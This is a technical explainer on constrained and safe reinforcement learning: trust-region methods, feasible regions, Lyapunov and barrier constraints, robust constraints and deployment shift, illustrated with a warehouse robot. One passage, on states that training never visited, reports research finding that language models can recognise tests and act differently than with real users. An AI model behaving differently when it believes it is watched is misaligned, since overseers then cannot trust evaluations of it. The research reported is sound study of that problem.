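The alternative is to give each run a cost of 1 if its original cost exceeds ℓ and 0 otherwise, then apply CPO. At ε = 0.02, a batch of 100 runs from a policy at the limit contains two runs over ℓ on average, and 13 per cent of batches contain none. Canary learns from every run with a nonzero original cost, but this advantage disappears for the crashing policy, because 98 per cent of its runs have zero original cost.

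Canary has a worst-case bound like CPO's, and neither bound includes estimation errors. Tangri and Calliess state that none of Canary's updates is guaranteed to satisfy the probability limit. Their experiments do not discount costs, which makes the bound infinite.

They trained each method 30 times on each of three simulated tasks with ε = 0.02. The table shows the share of training runs whose average violation probability over the second half of training was within the limit, followed by the reward. CVaR-CPO is a trust-region method that estimates CVaR from a learned distribution of costs, and CPO uses the cost of 1 for each bad run.

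| Task | CPO | CVaR-CPO | Canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with limited battery | 0% / 203 | 0% / 123 | 100% / 81 |
| Point, goal | 0% / 12.1 | 87% / 6.4 | 87% / 4.0 |
| Icy lake | 7% / 0.96 | 53% / 0.93 | 87% / 0.67 |

On every task, Canary was the most reliable of the three methods, or tied for most reliable, and earned the least reward. In the ant task, its violation probability was 0.2 per cent, a tenth of what the designer allowed.

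In both the ant and point tasks, all 30 runs settled at policies that broke the Cantelli condition. Most still met the probability limit because the condition is much stricter than the limit. Canary's safety in these tasks came from that slack in the inequality, not from updates that kept each policy within its constraint.

These experiments also show the weakness of the normal assumption. In the ant task, ℓ was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean. Under a normal distribution, the probability of exceeding it would be around one in a billion, but violations were about two million times as common.

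### Limiting the worst step

A limit on the total cost of a run may still allow a single very dangerous step. State-wise constrained policy optimisation (SCPO), which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2023, limits the highest cost of any one step.

It does so through a maximum Markov decision process, which adds the highest cost so far, M, to the state. Each step then has a new cost:

max(0, C − M)

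If the original costs are 0, 3, 1 and 5, the new costs are 0, 3, 0 and 2. They add up to 5, the highest of the original costs. Because the maximum is now a sum, a trust-region update like CPO's can limit its expected value.

The guarantee therefore still bounds an average over runs, with an allowance for the surrogate's error. If the crashing policy incurs its cost of 100 in a single step, its expected maximum cost is 0.02 × 100 = 2. The clipping policy's is 1, so both policies satisfy a limit of 2.

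If every violation has a cost of 1, SCPO's limit on the expected maximum cost is a limit on the probability that a run contains any violation. A limit of 0.01 allows violations in one run in 100, however many steps each of those runs spends in the hazard zone. Zhao and colleagues report that SCPO clearly outperformed earlier methods on simulated robot tasks, but its limit still applies to an average over runs and does not guarantee that every run is safe.

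### Safe now, but not for long

None of these limits ensures state-level feasibility, the ability to stay safe forever from the present state. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 35 metres ahead, no policy can prevent the collision, even though the car has not hit anything yet.

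Whether the car stays safe also depends on its policy. At 50 metres from the obstacle, a collision is avoidable, but a policy that brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs 67 metres to stop and will hit it. A policy's feasible region is the set of states from which that policy stays safe. It can never be larger than the set of states from which at least one policy stays safe.

In the braking simulations of Yang and colleagues, a policy trained for 50 steps soon reached a state from which a violation was inevitable. After 10,000 training steps, the policy avoided such states in the same situation. Training can enlarge the feasible region, but ordinary training does not guarantee that the region never shrinks.

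### A growing region of safe states

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration*, designed an update that does guarantee this, provided that the environment is deterministic and the learner knows the relevant functions exactly. Let N(s) be the number of steps until the current policy violates a constraint from state s. The constraint decay function is

F(s) = γ^N(s)

F(s) is 1 if the state s already violates the constraint, and it falls towards 0 as the violation moves further into the future. It is exactly 0 if the policy stays safe forever from s, so the feasible region is the set of states where F(s) = 0.

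The update has a separate rule for each side of the region's boundary:

- Inside the region, choose the action with the highest long-term reward among those whose next state s′ has F(s′) = 0.
- Outside the region, ignore reward and choose the action whose next state has the lowest F.

From any state in the old region, the new policy stays in that region, so it never violates the constraint. The new feasible region therefore contains the old one. The old policy's action always satisfies the rule inside the old region, so the update has a solution there. This is the same fallback as in the certified update, applied to each state separately.

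In the car example, at a speed of 20 metres per second, the softly braking policy's region starts 67 metres from the obstacle. Outside the region, braking harder delays the collision, so the new policy brakes as hard as it can. Starting 50 metres away at the same speed, it slows the car to about 12 metres per second, at which point even soft braking is enough to avoid the collision. After one update, the region at 20 metres per second starts just over 40 metres from the obstacle.

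Training can still violate the constraint even if the region grows. If some runs start outside the first policy's region, that policy violates the constraint on those runs. Preventing this requires every starting state to be in the first region, which is the state-level equivalent of starting from a feasible policy.

A more basic problem is that this state-level constraint excludes any random risk of entering the hazard zone, however small, while a CMDP can weigh such risks against reward. In the two-state warehouse task, driving fast enters the hazard zone one time in ten, so the only policy that stays safe forever always drives slowly. If the robot earns reward only for driving fast, that policy earns nothing, whereas the cost limit of 0.30 allowed a reward return of 3.33. If driving slowly also carried a tiny risk, no policy would have a feasible region.

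The neural-network version learns F from recorded transitions, so it does not need a model of the environment. Its estimates are never exactly 0, so it treats any state with F below 0.1 as feasible. With γ = 0.99, that includes states from which the policy will violate the constraint after 230 steps.

On four classic control tasks, Yang and colleagues' method had no violations from a grid of test states in three training runs. CPO also had none on two of the tasks, but it violated the constraint in 4 per cent of episodes when following another car and in all episodes when keeping a car in its lane. These four tasks have simple, known dynamics, which suits the theory. On four harder robot tasks, Yang and colleagues report that their method had some violations, but fewer than most of the other methods.

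### Lyapunov constraints

Lyapunov methods also impose a condition in every state. In control engineering, a Lyapunov function is a quantity that never rises as the system moves, so the system cannot leave the set of states where the function is below a given level. Chow and colleagues adapted the idea to CMDPs in 2018. With c(s) for the cost in state s, their condition has the form

c(s) + γ × the average of L(s′) ≤ L(s)

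where s′ is the next state under the new policy. L must also be at most d in the starting state.

If the condition holds everywhere, then L(s) is an upper bound on the expected future cost from every state. This follows from applying the condition again to L(s′), then to the state after that, and so on. The left side becomes the new policy's discounted total cost, which can never exceed L(s), so the new policy is feasible.

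A simple way to construct L is to spread the current policy's cost budget evenly over time. In the two-state task, the current policy has p = 0.2, a cost return of 0.177 and a budget of 0.123. Adding an auxiliary cost of 0.0123 to every step uses up this budget exactly and gives L(S) = 0.30 and L(H) = 1.28. In state S, the condition for a new policy becomes

0.9 × [0.1p × 1.28 + (1 − 0.1p) × 0.30] ≤ 0.30

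which allows any p up to 0.339. The true limit is 0.344, and the best certified bound for policies in general allowed only 0.265. The current policy always meets the condition as well, so the update is recursively feasible.

This example shows an advantage of checking each state, but the check needs more information. The learner has to know L exactly, along with either the probability of each next state or at least the average of L after every action. A bound like CPO's compares the costs of two policies over the states the current policy visits, while the Lyapunov condition has to hold even in states that policy has never visited. Yang and colleagues note that Chow and colleagues choose the auxiliary cost by linear programming. With a neural network, the learner can only approximate these quantities, so the proof no longer covers its updates.

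The guarantee also limits only the expected future cost. It does so from every state, which is stronger than limiting it from the starting state alone, but the robot with p = 0.339 still enters the hazard zone.

### Reducing risk at every conflicting update

Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, extend the constraint decay function to give more serious violations a higher value. The original depends only on whether and when a violation occurs. The extended function is still exactly 0 at states from which the policy stays safe forever. Its average over the starting states gives a single measure of risk, which their algorithm, cone-constrained policy optimisation (CCPO), tries to lower while raising reward.

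Raising reward and lowering risk may require opposite changes to the policy. Let g be the direction that raises reward fastest and r the direction that lowers risk fastest. If they conflict, CCPO removes from g the part that opposes r, and from r the part that opposes g. It then combines what is left of each with positive weights. These combinations form a cone, and every direction inside it raises reward and lowers risk to first order.

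For the earlier two-parameter policy, let g = (1, 0) and let r = (−1, −1), the direction that lowers cost. Removing from each vector the part that opposes the other leaves (0.5, −0.5) and (0, −1). CCPO's weights give these equal influence and produce the direction (0.293, −0.707). A step of length 0.141 in this direction raises reward by 0.054 and lowers cost by 0.077. With no budget left, a CPO step of the same length would raise reward by 0.100 and leave cost unchanged. CCPO therefore gains less reward but reduces risk further, even if the policy already meets the designer's limit.

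Hao and colleagues prove that each such update raises reward and lowers risk if the gradients are exact and the step is short enough given the curvature of both measures. The step can be finite, and its maximum length does not depend on how sharply the two directions conflict. Under a further assumption that excludes flat regions where the risk is still high, CCPO brings the risk close to its minimum in a finite number of steps and keeps it there.

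These theorems provide a guarantee for infeasible policies, which CPO's proofs do not, but they do not show that a feasible policy exists. The minimum risk may be above zero, and a risk close to zero is a much weaker guarantee than a risk of zero. If violations count fully and γ is 0.99, a policy that violates its constraint at step 230 on 10 per cent of its runs can have a risk of about 0.01, because discounting again gives late harm little weight. The theory also assumes deterministic dynamics, and an algorithm with sampled gradients would need the smoothness constants, which are hard to obtain for neural networks.

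In an emergency-braking test from 15 starting states, CCPO and CPO both avoided the obstacle every time. CCPO's cost averaged 1.05 per cent above the optimum, and CPO's averaged 39 per cent above it.

The next table shows violation rates and rewards on four simulated robot tasks, averaged over the last tenth of each of five training runs. It includes feasible region iteration, a method that also uses the constraint decay function.

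| Task | CPO | Feasible region iteration | CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 50.2% / 22.4 | 4.8% / 18.1 | 4.9% / 23.7 |
| Car, goal | 46.9% / 12.7 | 6.6% / 30.7 | 0.5% / 28.6 |
| Four-legged, goal | 4.8% / 25.7 | 8.3% / 10.1 | 0.3% / 25.1 |
| Racecar, goal | 26.1% / 17.7 | 83.6% / 25.9 | 4.5% / 13.9 |

CCPO had far fewer violations than CPO on every task, with about the same reward or more on three of them. Part of the difference arises because CPO's goal does not include reducing violations once the expected cost is within its limit. Feasible region iteration had a violation rate of 84 per cent on the racecar task, so a guarantee that holds for exact functions can fail badly when a neural network learns them.

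## Does a feasible path lead to the best feasible policy?

Recursive feasibility guarantees that the last policy is feasible, but its reward may be far below that of the best feasible policy. For example, an update that always keeps the current policy is recursively feasible. The exact update of Achiam and colleagues also guarantees that the true reward return never falls, so the last policy is at least as good as the first. It can still be far from optimal, because small steps may end at a policy that no small feasible change improves. Whether the learner can get stuck in this way depends mainly on which policies it can represent.

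### A costly stretch between two safe routes

Suppose the warehouse robot passes two junctions on every trip and turns left or right at each. Two turns in the same direction keep it out of the hazard zone. One left and one right turn take it through the zone, at a cost of 10. Left turns shorten the trip, so the reward is 4 plus 3 for each left turn. The robot can't tell the junctions apart or remember its first turn, so its policy has a single parameter, the probability p of turning left. Ignoring discounting,

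J = 4 + 6p

J_C = 20p(1 − p)

With a cost limit of 2.5, the feasible policies are those with p at most 0.146 or at least 0.854. The best is p = 1, which has a reward return of 10 and no cost.

Training starts at p = 0.05, with a reward return of 4.3. Small feasible steps take p up to 0.146, where the reward return is 4.88. Any further small increase breaks the limit, and any decrease lowers the reward return, so training stops there. Every policy along the way is feasible and the reward return never falls, but the final policy's reward return is less than half that of the best feasible policy.

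A trust region with δ = 0.01 allows a step of about 0.05 from this point, while the infeasible stretch is 0.71 wide. Crossing it in one step would require a δ of about 1.25. Even then, CPO would reject the policy that always turns left. CPO's surrogate uses the states that the current policy visits. In those states, the robot has usually just turned right, so a left turn at the second junction leads into the hazard zone. The surrogate therefore predicts a cost return of 14.6 for a policy whose true cost return is 0.

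A primal-dual method can cross the stretch because it tolerates violations. With steps of the same length and a multiplier step size of 0.01, the penalty grows too slowly to stop the robot. The robot runs 11 infeasible policies, with a total cost regret of about 18, and then approaches p = 1. With a multiplier step size of 1, the penalty turns it back at p = 0.22. In a simulator, the slow multiplier is clearly the better choice. On a real warehouse floor, reaching the better final policy would require running 11 policies that break the limit, some by almost 100 per cent.

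### When the learner can represent every policy

The trap disappears if the robot can remember its first turn. It can then learn to repeat that turn, and gradually make the first turn a left more often. No policy on this path needs to be near the limit.

This works for any finite CMDP if the learner can use any stationary policy, meaning any rule whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. It works because both returns are linear in the policy's occupancy measure, which is the share of discounted time the policy spends on each state-action pair, and the set of feasible occupancy measures is convex. C-TRPO's convergence proof also uses this convexity.

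Every point on the line from the current feasible policy to the best one is feasible, and the reward rises at a constant rate along that line. An arbitrarily small feasible change can therefore always improve a feasible policy that is not optimal.

Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2023), in *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, give the policies on this line explicitly. If ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the shares of time that policies π₁ and π₂ spend in each state, the policy at position α is

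π_α(a|s) = [ αρ₁(s)π₁(a|s) + (1 − α)ρ₂(s)π₂(a|s) ] / [ αρ₁(s) + (1 − α)ρ₂(s) ]

The policy that visits a state more often has more influence there. Halfway between the robot's first policy (p = 0.05) and the policy of always turning left, the robot turns left at the first junction 52.5 per cent of the time. It then turns left with probability 0.955 if it first turned left, and 0.05 if it first turned right. The cost return is 0.475, half its starting value, and the reward return is 7.15.

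Zeng and colleagues use the formula to prove that the policies above any given reward level form a connected set, assuming that the system keeps visiting every state under every policy. Their path does not depend on the reward function, so treating costs as negative rewards shows that it also keeps the policy within several cost limits at once.

The constant rise in reward along the line rules out traps among occupancy measures, which connectedness alone would not do. Zeng and colleagues illustrate why connectedness is not enough with a function shaped like a volcano. The points above any given height are connected, but a gradient method that starts exactly at the bottom of the crater stays there because the bottom is flat.

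The argument fails for a restricted policy class because the points between two policies may lie outside the class. If the forgetful robot always turned left on half of its trips and always right on the other half, its reward return would be 7 and its cost return 0. The nearest equivalent in the class, p = 0.5, has the same reward return but a cost return of 5.

Some neural networks do have connected feasible sets. Zeng and colleagues extend their result to a class of very large networks, if there are finitely many states and each gives the network a different input. The forgetful robot violates the second condition because a junction looks the same to it whichever way it turned before.

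### What the convergence theorems cover

The convergence theorem for the smooth flow behind C-TRPO requires a learner that can represent every policy, so it covers the robot that remembers its first turn but not the forgetful one. If several feasible policies share the highest reward, Milosevic and colleagues show that the flow ends at the one closest to the starting policy in the barrier's measure of distance. Among those policies, it reaches as few of its cost limits as possible. For example, if one of two equally rewarding routes uses the whole cost budget and the other leaves some, the flow ends at a policy that leaves some budget and earns the same reward.

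For general policy classes, the theorems guarantee much less. Mestres and colleagues note that the returns are generally non-convex in the parameters, which makes the problem NP-hard, so they aim for a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point and prove that their algorithm converges to such points. At a KKT point, the policy is feasible and some weighting of the cost gradients exactly cancels the reward gradient, with no weight on limits that still have slack. The trapped robot is at a KKT point. At p = 0.146, the reward return rises by 6 per unit of p and the cost return by 14.1, so a weight of 0.42 on cost cancels the gain.

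Usmanova and colleagues show that LB-SGD, the log-barrier method with cautious step lengths, comes close to the best feasible value when the problem is convex. For non-convex problems, they guarantee only that it reaches an approximate KKT point.

Ni and Kamgarpour recover a guarantee of near-optimality by assuming more about the policy class. For a policy π with remaining budgets Bᵢ under its m cost limits, they prove

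J(π*) − J(π) ≤ mη + (√ε_bias / (1 − γ)) × (1 + Σᵢ η/Bᵢ) + (M_h/μ_F) × ‖∇(barrier objective)‖

where π* is the best feasible policy of any kind and η is the weight of the barrier. The last term shrinks as training converges. The middle term depends on ε_bias, which measures how badly the policy class fits the advantages, on average over the states and actions of the best policy. It is zero for a table of action probabilities in softmax form, and richer classes reduce it.

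For a restricted class, the middle term can be large. With γ = 0.99, an ε_bias of just 0.0001 and a single budget equal to η, the term is 2, where the highest possible return is 100. For the forgetful robot, the term has to be large enough to cover the gap between 4.88 and 10, so the bound would still hold but would not guarantee a good policy.

The constant μ_F measures how strongly the parameters influence the robot's behaviour. Ni and Kamgarpour show that for softmax policies μ_F falls to zero as the policy becomes deterministic, so they suggest keeping the parameters within a bounded range. This range excludes fully deterministic policies such as "always left", but that usually lowers the best return only slightly. If p can be at most 0.99, the best reward return is 9.94 instead of 10.

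### The bias of a fixed barrier

The term mη in that bound comes from keeping a barrier in the objective. Suppose there is one cost limit and a policy maximises J + η log B. A small move from this policy towards the best feasible policy cannot raise the objective. In terms of occupancy measures, this means that the best feasible policy gains at most η/B in reward for each unit of cost it adds. It can add at most B without breaking the limit, so the loss in reward from using the barrier is at most η. Each further limit adds another η to the bound.

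This loss is usually small. With η = 0.1, the forgetful robot stops at p = 0.129 instead of 0.146 and loses 0.10 in reward, while being on the wrong side of the infeasible stretch loses it 5.1. A smaller η reduces the loss further but lets the policy move closer to the limit, where a safe update needs more data.

A fixed barrier can do more damage if the path to the best policy passes close to the limit. Suppose a trip through the hazard zone has a cost of 4.8 instead of 10. The cost return then peaks at 2.4 when p = 0.5, so every value of p is feasible. With η = 1, the barrier objective still has a local peak at p = 0.20, and training that starts at p = 0.05 ends there with a reward return of 5.2. With η = 0.1, training reaches p = 1.

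C-TRPO's barrier is part of the distance between policies, so it adds no bias to the objective. When the policy has a single parameter, the barrier changes the speed of the smooth flow but not its direction, so the robot would also get through. But if a trip through the zone has a cost of 10, the same flow stops at p = 0.146 like the others.

### Does staying away from the limit improve the final reward?

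In their paper on C3PO, Milosevic and colleagues argue that enforcing constraints during training can raise the final reward, contrary to the usual expectation. In a neural network's parameter space, the cost limit is a curved surface that can contain many local optima. A policy that reaches this surface early may settle at a poor one. A policy that follows the central path stays inside the feasible set for longer and approaches the limit later, perhaps near a better optimum.

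This is plausible, but the theory of central paths does not prove it. The theory applies to the linear problem over occupancy measures, which has no inferior local optima. Milosevic and colleagues acknowledge that many kinds of method converge to the best policy there. The claimed advantage arises only for restricted policy classes, which the theory doesn't cover. The robot that stopped at p = 0.20 also shows that keeping away from the limit can get a policy stuck, although a receding barrier is less likely to do so.

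The experimental results are mixed. Among the methods that met the cost limit, C3PO had the highest reward on only two of the eight tasks in Milosevic and colleagues' benchmark, the hopper and the point robot that pushes an object. It exceeded the limit on two others. On the half-cheetah, it had the lowest reward of all the methods, and a primal-dual method had the highest reward among those within the limit.

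The most informative comparison is with P3O, which uses the same penalty but lets a step use the whole budget. Both methods met the limit on five tasks. C3PO's reward was slightly lower on the ant and the humanoid, slightly higher on the hopper, and much higher on the racecar (25.9 against 0.9) and the pushing task (4.5 against 0.7). These last two results support the argument, but C3PO also raised its penalty weight gradually, while P3O used its designers' recommended settings, so the gain may not come from the central path. Milosevic and colleagues also describe their plots of improved final reward as "hand-picked". A better test would vary only the share of the budget that a step may use.

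### Guarantees for a mixture of policies

Primal-dual guarantees often apply to a mixture of the policies produced in training instead of the last one. In *Confident Natural Policy Gradient for Local Planning in q_π-realizable Constrained MDPs*, Tian, Yang and Szepesvári (2024) prove such a guarantee for the mixture their algorithm returns, in problems that may have infinitely many states. They assume that a linear function of known features can approximate the value functions of every policy, and that the learner can restart a simulator from any state it has already visited.

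With high probability, the mixture's reward return is within a chosen ε of the best. Tian and colleagues give two versions of the cost guarantee. Relaxed feasibility lets the mixture exceed the limit by up to ε, while strict feasibility allows no violation. The strict version is harder to achieve when the feasible set is small. They measure the set's size by Slater's constant, the largest margin by which any policy can satisfy the limit, and cite a lower bound on the data needed, which quadruples when this constant halves.

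None of this guarantees that the last policy meets the cost limit. Suppose the forgetful robot's training alternates between p = 0 and p = 0.5. The mixture has a cost return of 2.5, exactly the limit, and a reward return of 5.5, more than the trapped robot's 4.88. But if training ends on p = 0.5, the last policy has a cost return of 5, twice the limit. To use the guarantee, the operator has to store all the policies and draw one at random.

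In a finite CMDP with all stationary policies allowed, a single policy can replace the mixture. Zeng and colleagues' formula combines any two policies into one whose returns are the average of theirs, and it extends to more than two. For the alternating robot, the combined policy turns left at the first junction with probability 0.25, and at the second with probability 0.5 after a left turn and 0.167 after a right turn. Its cost return is 2.5, the same as the mixture's, but the robot has to remember its first turn to follow this policy. Averaging the weights of two neural networks does not generally produce a policy with the average of their returns.

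Ni and Kamgarpour list the guarantees of seven policy-gradient algorithms for CMDPs. For five of them, the reward and constraint guarantees both hold only on average over training. The other two, LB-SGD and a primal-dual method with extra regularisation, guarantee a near-optimal last policy. Primal-dual methods can therefore have a guarantee for the last policy, but the basic primal-dual theory does not provide one.

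### How the starting policy affects the result

When the feasible set is disconnected, the starting policy determines which part the learner explores. If the start is infeasible, the recovery step determines the part by lowering the cost, without regard to reward. If the forgetful robot starts at p = 0.45, recovery lowers p to 0.146, where the reward return is 4.88. If it starts at p = 0.55, recovery raises p to 0.854, and ordinary updates then move the policy towards the full reward of 10. A network with random initial weights could easily start on either side.

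A very cautious starting policy is feasible but produces little information about better policies. If the robot can remember its first turn but its starting policy turns left with probability 0.001, there is a 90 per cent chance that it never turns left at the first junction in a batch of 100 trips. In that case, it learns nothing about what a second left turn would do. In softmax form, a probability p also changes with its parameter at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), which is about 48 times smaller at p = 0.001 than at p = 0.05. The best policy is still reachable by small feasible steps, but plain gradient steps may take a very long time to reach it.

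*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) states the prior knowledge its method needs. The learner starts with a rough model of the environment and a bound on the model's error. At least one policy must stay under the cost limit by a fixed margin in every environment that the bound allows. When the initial model is worse, fewer policies meet this condition, and those that do tend to be more cautious.

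To get beyond such a start, Vignola and colleagues require each new policy to satisfy the cost limit in several sampled models at once and to collect a minimum amount of information. The information requirement forces exploration only when the most rewarding policy would provide too little information. Under their assumptions, the policies stay feasible with high probability and the learner finds a near-optimal one after finitely many episodes.

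A model can also let the learner jump across some gaps between feasible policies. At p = 0.05, the forgetful robot turns left twice on one trip in 400. After several thousand trips, the learner could have enough data to model two left turns as harmless, and could switch to p = 1 without trying anything in between. This depends on the first policies producing the data the model needs. Vignola and colleagues note that optimistic exploration is not enough in constrained problems, because the feasible set may not expand far enough to include the best solution.

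*GoSafe* (2021) describes how to explore a separate feasible region without first predicting whether it is safe. It builds on SafeOpt, which tries only policies in the region connected to its starting policy. *GoSafe* also tries policies outside this region, but monitors the system's state during the trial and switches to a known safe backup policy while recovery is still possible. Under assumptions about the system's dynamics, it finds the best safe policy overall while avoiding failures with high probability. The forgetful robot could test "always left" in this way if its backup policy could continue safely after the first left turn. A CPO update cannot do this because it accepts or rejects a whole policy before the robot runs it.

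## What does the guarantee say about the final policy after deployment?

The guarantee covers one policy running in one environment, with one distribution of starting states and one cost function. If any of these changes after training, a feasible policy can become infeasible even without further updates. An operator can bound the effect of some changes in advance, but can find others only by testing the policy in its deployment environment and monitoring it there.

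### A different start or a different environment

The cost return is an average over starting states, so it depends on how often each one occurs. Suppose the warehouse robot's trips start at two loading bays. The expected cost is 0 from the first bay and 10 from the second, which is next to the hazard zone. If 20 per cent of training trips start at the second bay, the cost return is 2, within the limit of 2.5. If half of the trips start there after deployment, the cost return rises to 5 and exceeds the limit, although no route has become more dangerous. An operator who records costs separately for each bay can calculate the new cost return before changing the schedule.

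A change in the environment is harder to calculate, but the argument behind the performance difference identity gives a bound. Keep the policy fixed, and suppose that the probabilities of the next state change by at most ε in total variation for every state and action. Costs lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the state and action. Let V be the policy's expected future cost in the training environment. Now run the policy in the new environment and add up

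Cₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

with weight γᵗ on step t. The V terms cancel in pairs as before, which leaves the new cost return minus the old one.

In the training environment, each term would average zero. In the new one, it averages γ times the change in the expected value of V(sₜ₊₁). Since V lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), moving a share ε of the probability changes that expected value by at most ε/(1 − γ). The weights γᵗ add up to 1/(1 − γ), so

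change in cost return ≤ γε / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 9.9. A change that affects one step in 1,000 could raise a policy's cost return from 20 to 29.9, which is above a cost limit of 25.

The bound is nearly exact when mistakes are permanent. Suppose a robot incurs no cost in training, but after deployment its wheels jam with probability 0.001 at each step and leave it in the hazard zone for good. Its cost return then rises from 0 to 9.0.

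When the robot recovers quickly, the bound is much larger than the actual rise in cost return. In the two-state task with γ = 0.9, suppose a wet floor raises the chance that a fast drive ends in the hazard zone from 0.10 to 0.15. The bound allows a rise of 4.5, but the best feasible policy's cost return rises only from 0.30 to 0.44. Even this small rise makes the policy infeasible, because its cost return was already at the limit. Training for the highest reward often produces a policy at the limit, and any change that increases such a policy's cost return causes a violation.

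### Robust constraints

A robust constraint requires the policy to be feasible in every environment in a chosen set, called the uncertainty set. If the designer of the two-state task allows for any chance between 0.10 and 0.15, the robot may drive fast with probability at most 0.229 instead of 0.344. On a dry floor, this reduces its reward by about a third.

The exact induction still works if each update requires a candidate's certified cost to be at most d in every environment in the set, since a current policy that is feasible in all of them always meets that requirement. The worst case is hard to compute, however, because the worst environment depends on the policy.

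*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) adapts CPO to this problem. Its algorithm, robust constrained policy optimisation (RCPO), searches for the transition probabilities that are worst for the current policy's reward and takes a trust-region step under those. It then finds the probabilities that are worst for the constraint and projects the new policy back to one that is predicted to satisfy it.

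They claim that RCPO ensures constraint satisfaction throughout training, but their theorem allows violations. Part of the allowance is

3√(number of actions) × √(δ/2) / (1 − γ)³

With two actions, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this part alone is 300,000, while no cost return can exceed 100. The evidence for the practical method is experimental, as it is for CPO. On a gambling task and a small grid task, RCPO met the worst-case constraint while the non-robust projection method PCPO violated it. On a third small task, both met it. A neural-network version met its constraint in a point-robot task with added noise and earned more reward than CPO and PCPO.

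Primal-dual methods have an extra difficulty here because strong duality can fail. In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) construct a two-state problem in which it does fail, so optimising over the multiplier gives a different value from that of the best feasible policy. Their algorithm avoids multipliers, and they prove that, under some regularity conditions, it comes close to the best policy that is feasible in the worst case.

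Most of these methods let the worst case vary independently for each state and action. The robot then has to prepare for combinations of conditions that may never occur, such as a wet floor in every other metre of an aisle. Dropping the independence assumption makes finding the best policy NP-hard, even without a cost limit, according to *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025).

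The designer also has to choose a large enough set. If the floor freezes and the chance of entering the hazard zone rises to 0.3, the robust policy's cost return is 0.58, nearly twice its limit.

### States that training never visited

Two policies that agree in every state visited during training produce the same runs with the same probabilities, so they have the same cost return. They may still differ completely in all other states. Suppose the warehouse robot trains only in daylight. A policy that stops for people in the dark and one that drives into them can have identical training records, and recording more daytime driving would not reveal the difference.

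The trust region would not prevent an update from the first of these two policies to the second, because the average KL divergence between them over the daytime states is zero.

The gap matters more if the system can distinguish a test from real use, since it can then behave differently in each. Research on language models shows that this is possible, though none of that research concerns trust-region methods. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users.

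Models trained in the usual way can also recognise tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Berglund and colleagues found that frontier models classify transcripts as evaluation or deployment with accuracy well above chance. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic as reporting that its model Claude Opus 4.7 showed written signs of recognising the test in about 9 per cent of transcripts from one alignment evaluation.

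It is less clear how much this recognition changes behaviour. Schoen and colleagues changed the rate of covert actions by adding or removing reasoning about being tested, but Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects from a similar intervention on open-weight models. Models may also recognise a test without writing that they do, so *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats its counts of such remarks as a lower bound.

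The best remedy is to train and test the policy in more of the conditions it will face, for example by running the robot at night under supervision. Protection that does not depend on the policy also helps, such as a mechanical speed limiter, which works in the dark even if nobody tested the policy there.

### Switching off the policy's randomness

CMDP training usually produces a stochastic policy, but operators often prefer a deterministic one. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. The easiest way to remove the randomness is to take the most likely action in every state, but the training guarantee does not cover the new policy this creates.

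Suppose a robot has a risky action with a cost and reward of 1, and a safe action with a cost and reward of 0. If the average cost may be at most 0.6 per step, the best policy takes the risky action 60 per cent of the time. Its deterministic version, which picks the more probable action at every step, always takes the risky action, at a cost of 1 per step. With a limit of 0.4, the deterministic version would always take the safe action and earn no reward.

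If the robot can count its steps, a better deterministic policy is to take the risky action on six steps out of every ten, which has the same average cost and reward as the random policy. Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard in general. McMahan's algorithm finds a nearly optimal one in polynomial time by tracking how much reward the policy still has to earn, but it needs a known model with finitely many states and actions.

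*Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) shows that deterministic policies can be as good as stochastic ones in continuous problems. One intuition is that a robot rarely sees exactly the same state twice, so it can take the risky action in 60 per cent of similar states instead of 60 per cent of the time in each. But removing the noise from a trained policy does not necessarily produce a good deterministic one.

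For policies that add random noise to a chosen action, Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use a bound on the change in cost return when the noise is off:

Lσ√n

Here σ is the size of the noise, n is the number of action dimensions, and L limits how much the cost return can change per unit change in the actions. With eight motors (n = 8) and σ = 0.1, the bound is 0.28L. A designer who knows L can lower the cost limit by this amount during training or reduce the noise before training ends.

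L grows with the length of a run, and it may not be finite if the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard zone. Suppose the robot's intended path runs a centimetre inside the edge. The robot is in the zone about half of the time with noise, but all of the time without it. Removing the noise can also lower the cost, as it did in FCPO's test on the point-circle task. The operator should therefore test the deterministic policy.

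### Harms that the cost function leaves out

A policy can satisfy its limit perfectly and still do harm that the cost function does not count. If C is the cost used in training and C* is the harm the designer cares about, then

true cost return = J_C(π) + E[ Σₜ γᵗ (C*ₜ − Cₜ) ]

where the average is over the runs of π itself. With γ = 0.99, missing an average harm of 0.005 per step adds 0.5 to the true cost return. This is the warehouse robot's entire cost budget when its measured cost return is 2 and its limit is 2.5.

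Checking the cost function on data from early policies may not reveal the problem, because later policies visit other states, and the constraint itself can push them there. If the cost function penalises entering the hazard zone but not brushing past workers, the robot may avoid the zone by taking a crowded aisle, which lowers its measured cost but causes more near misses.

Some harms depend on context that is hard to list in advance. Alt (2026) notes in *SayDo* that pouring a clear liquid into a waste beaker is ordinary laboratory work, unless the liquid is bleach and the beaker contains acid. A cost function that counts only spills assigns both cases zero cost.

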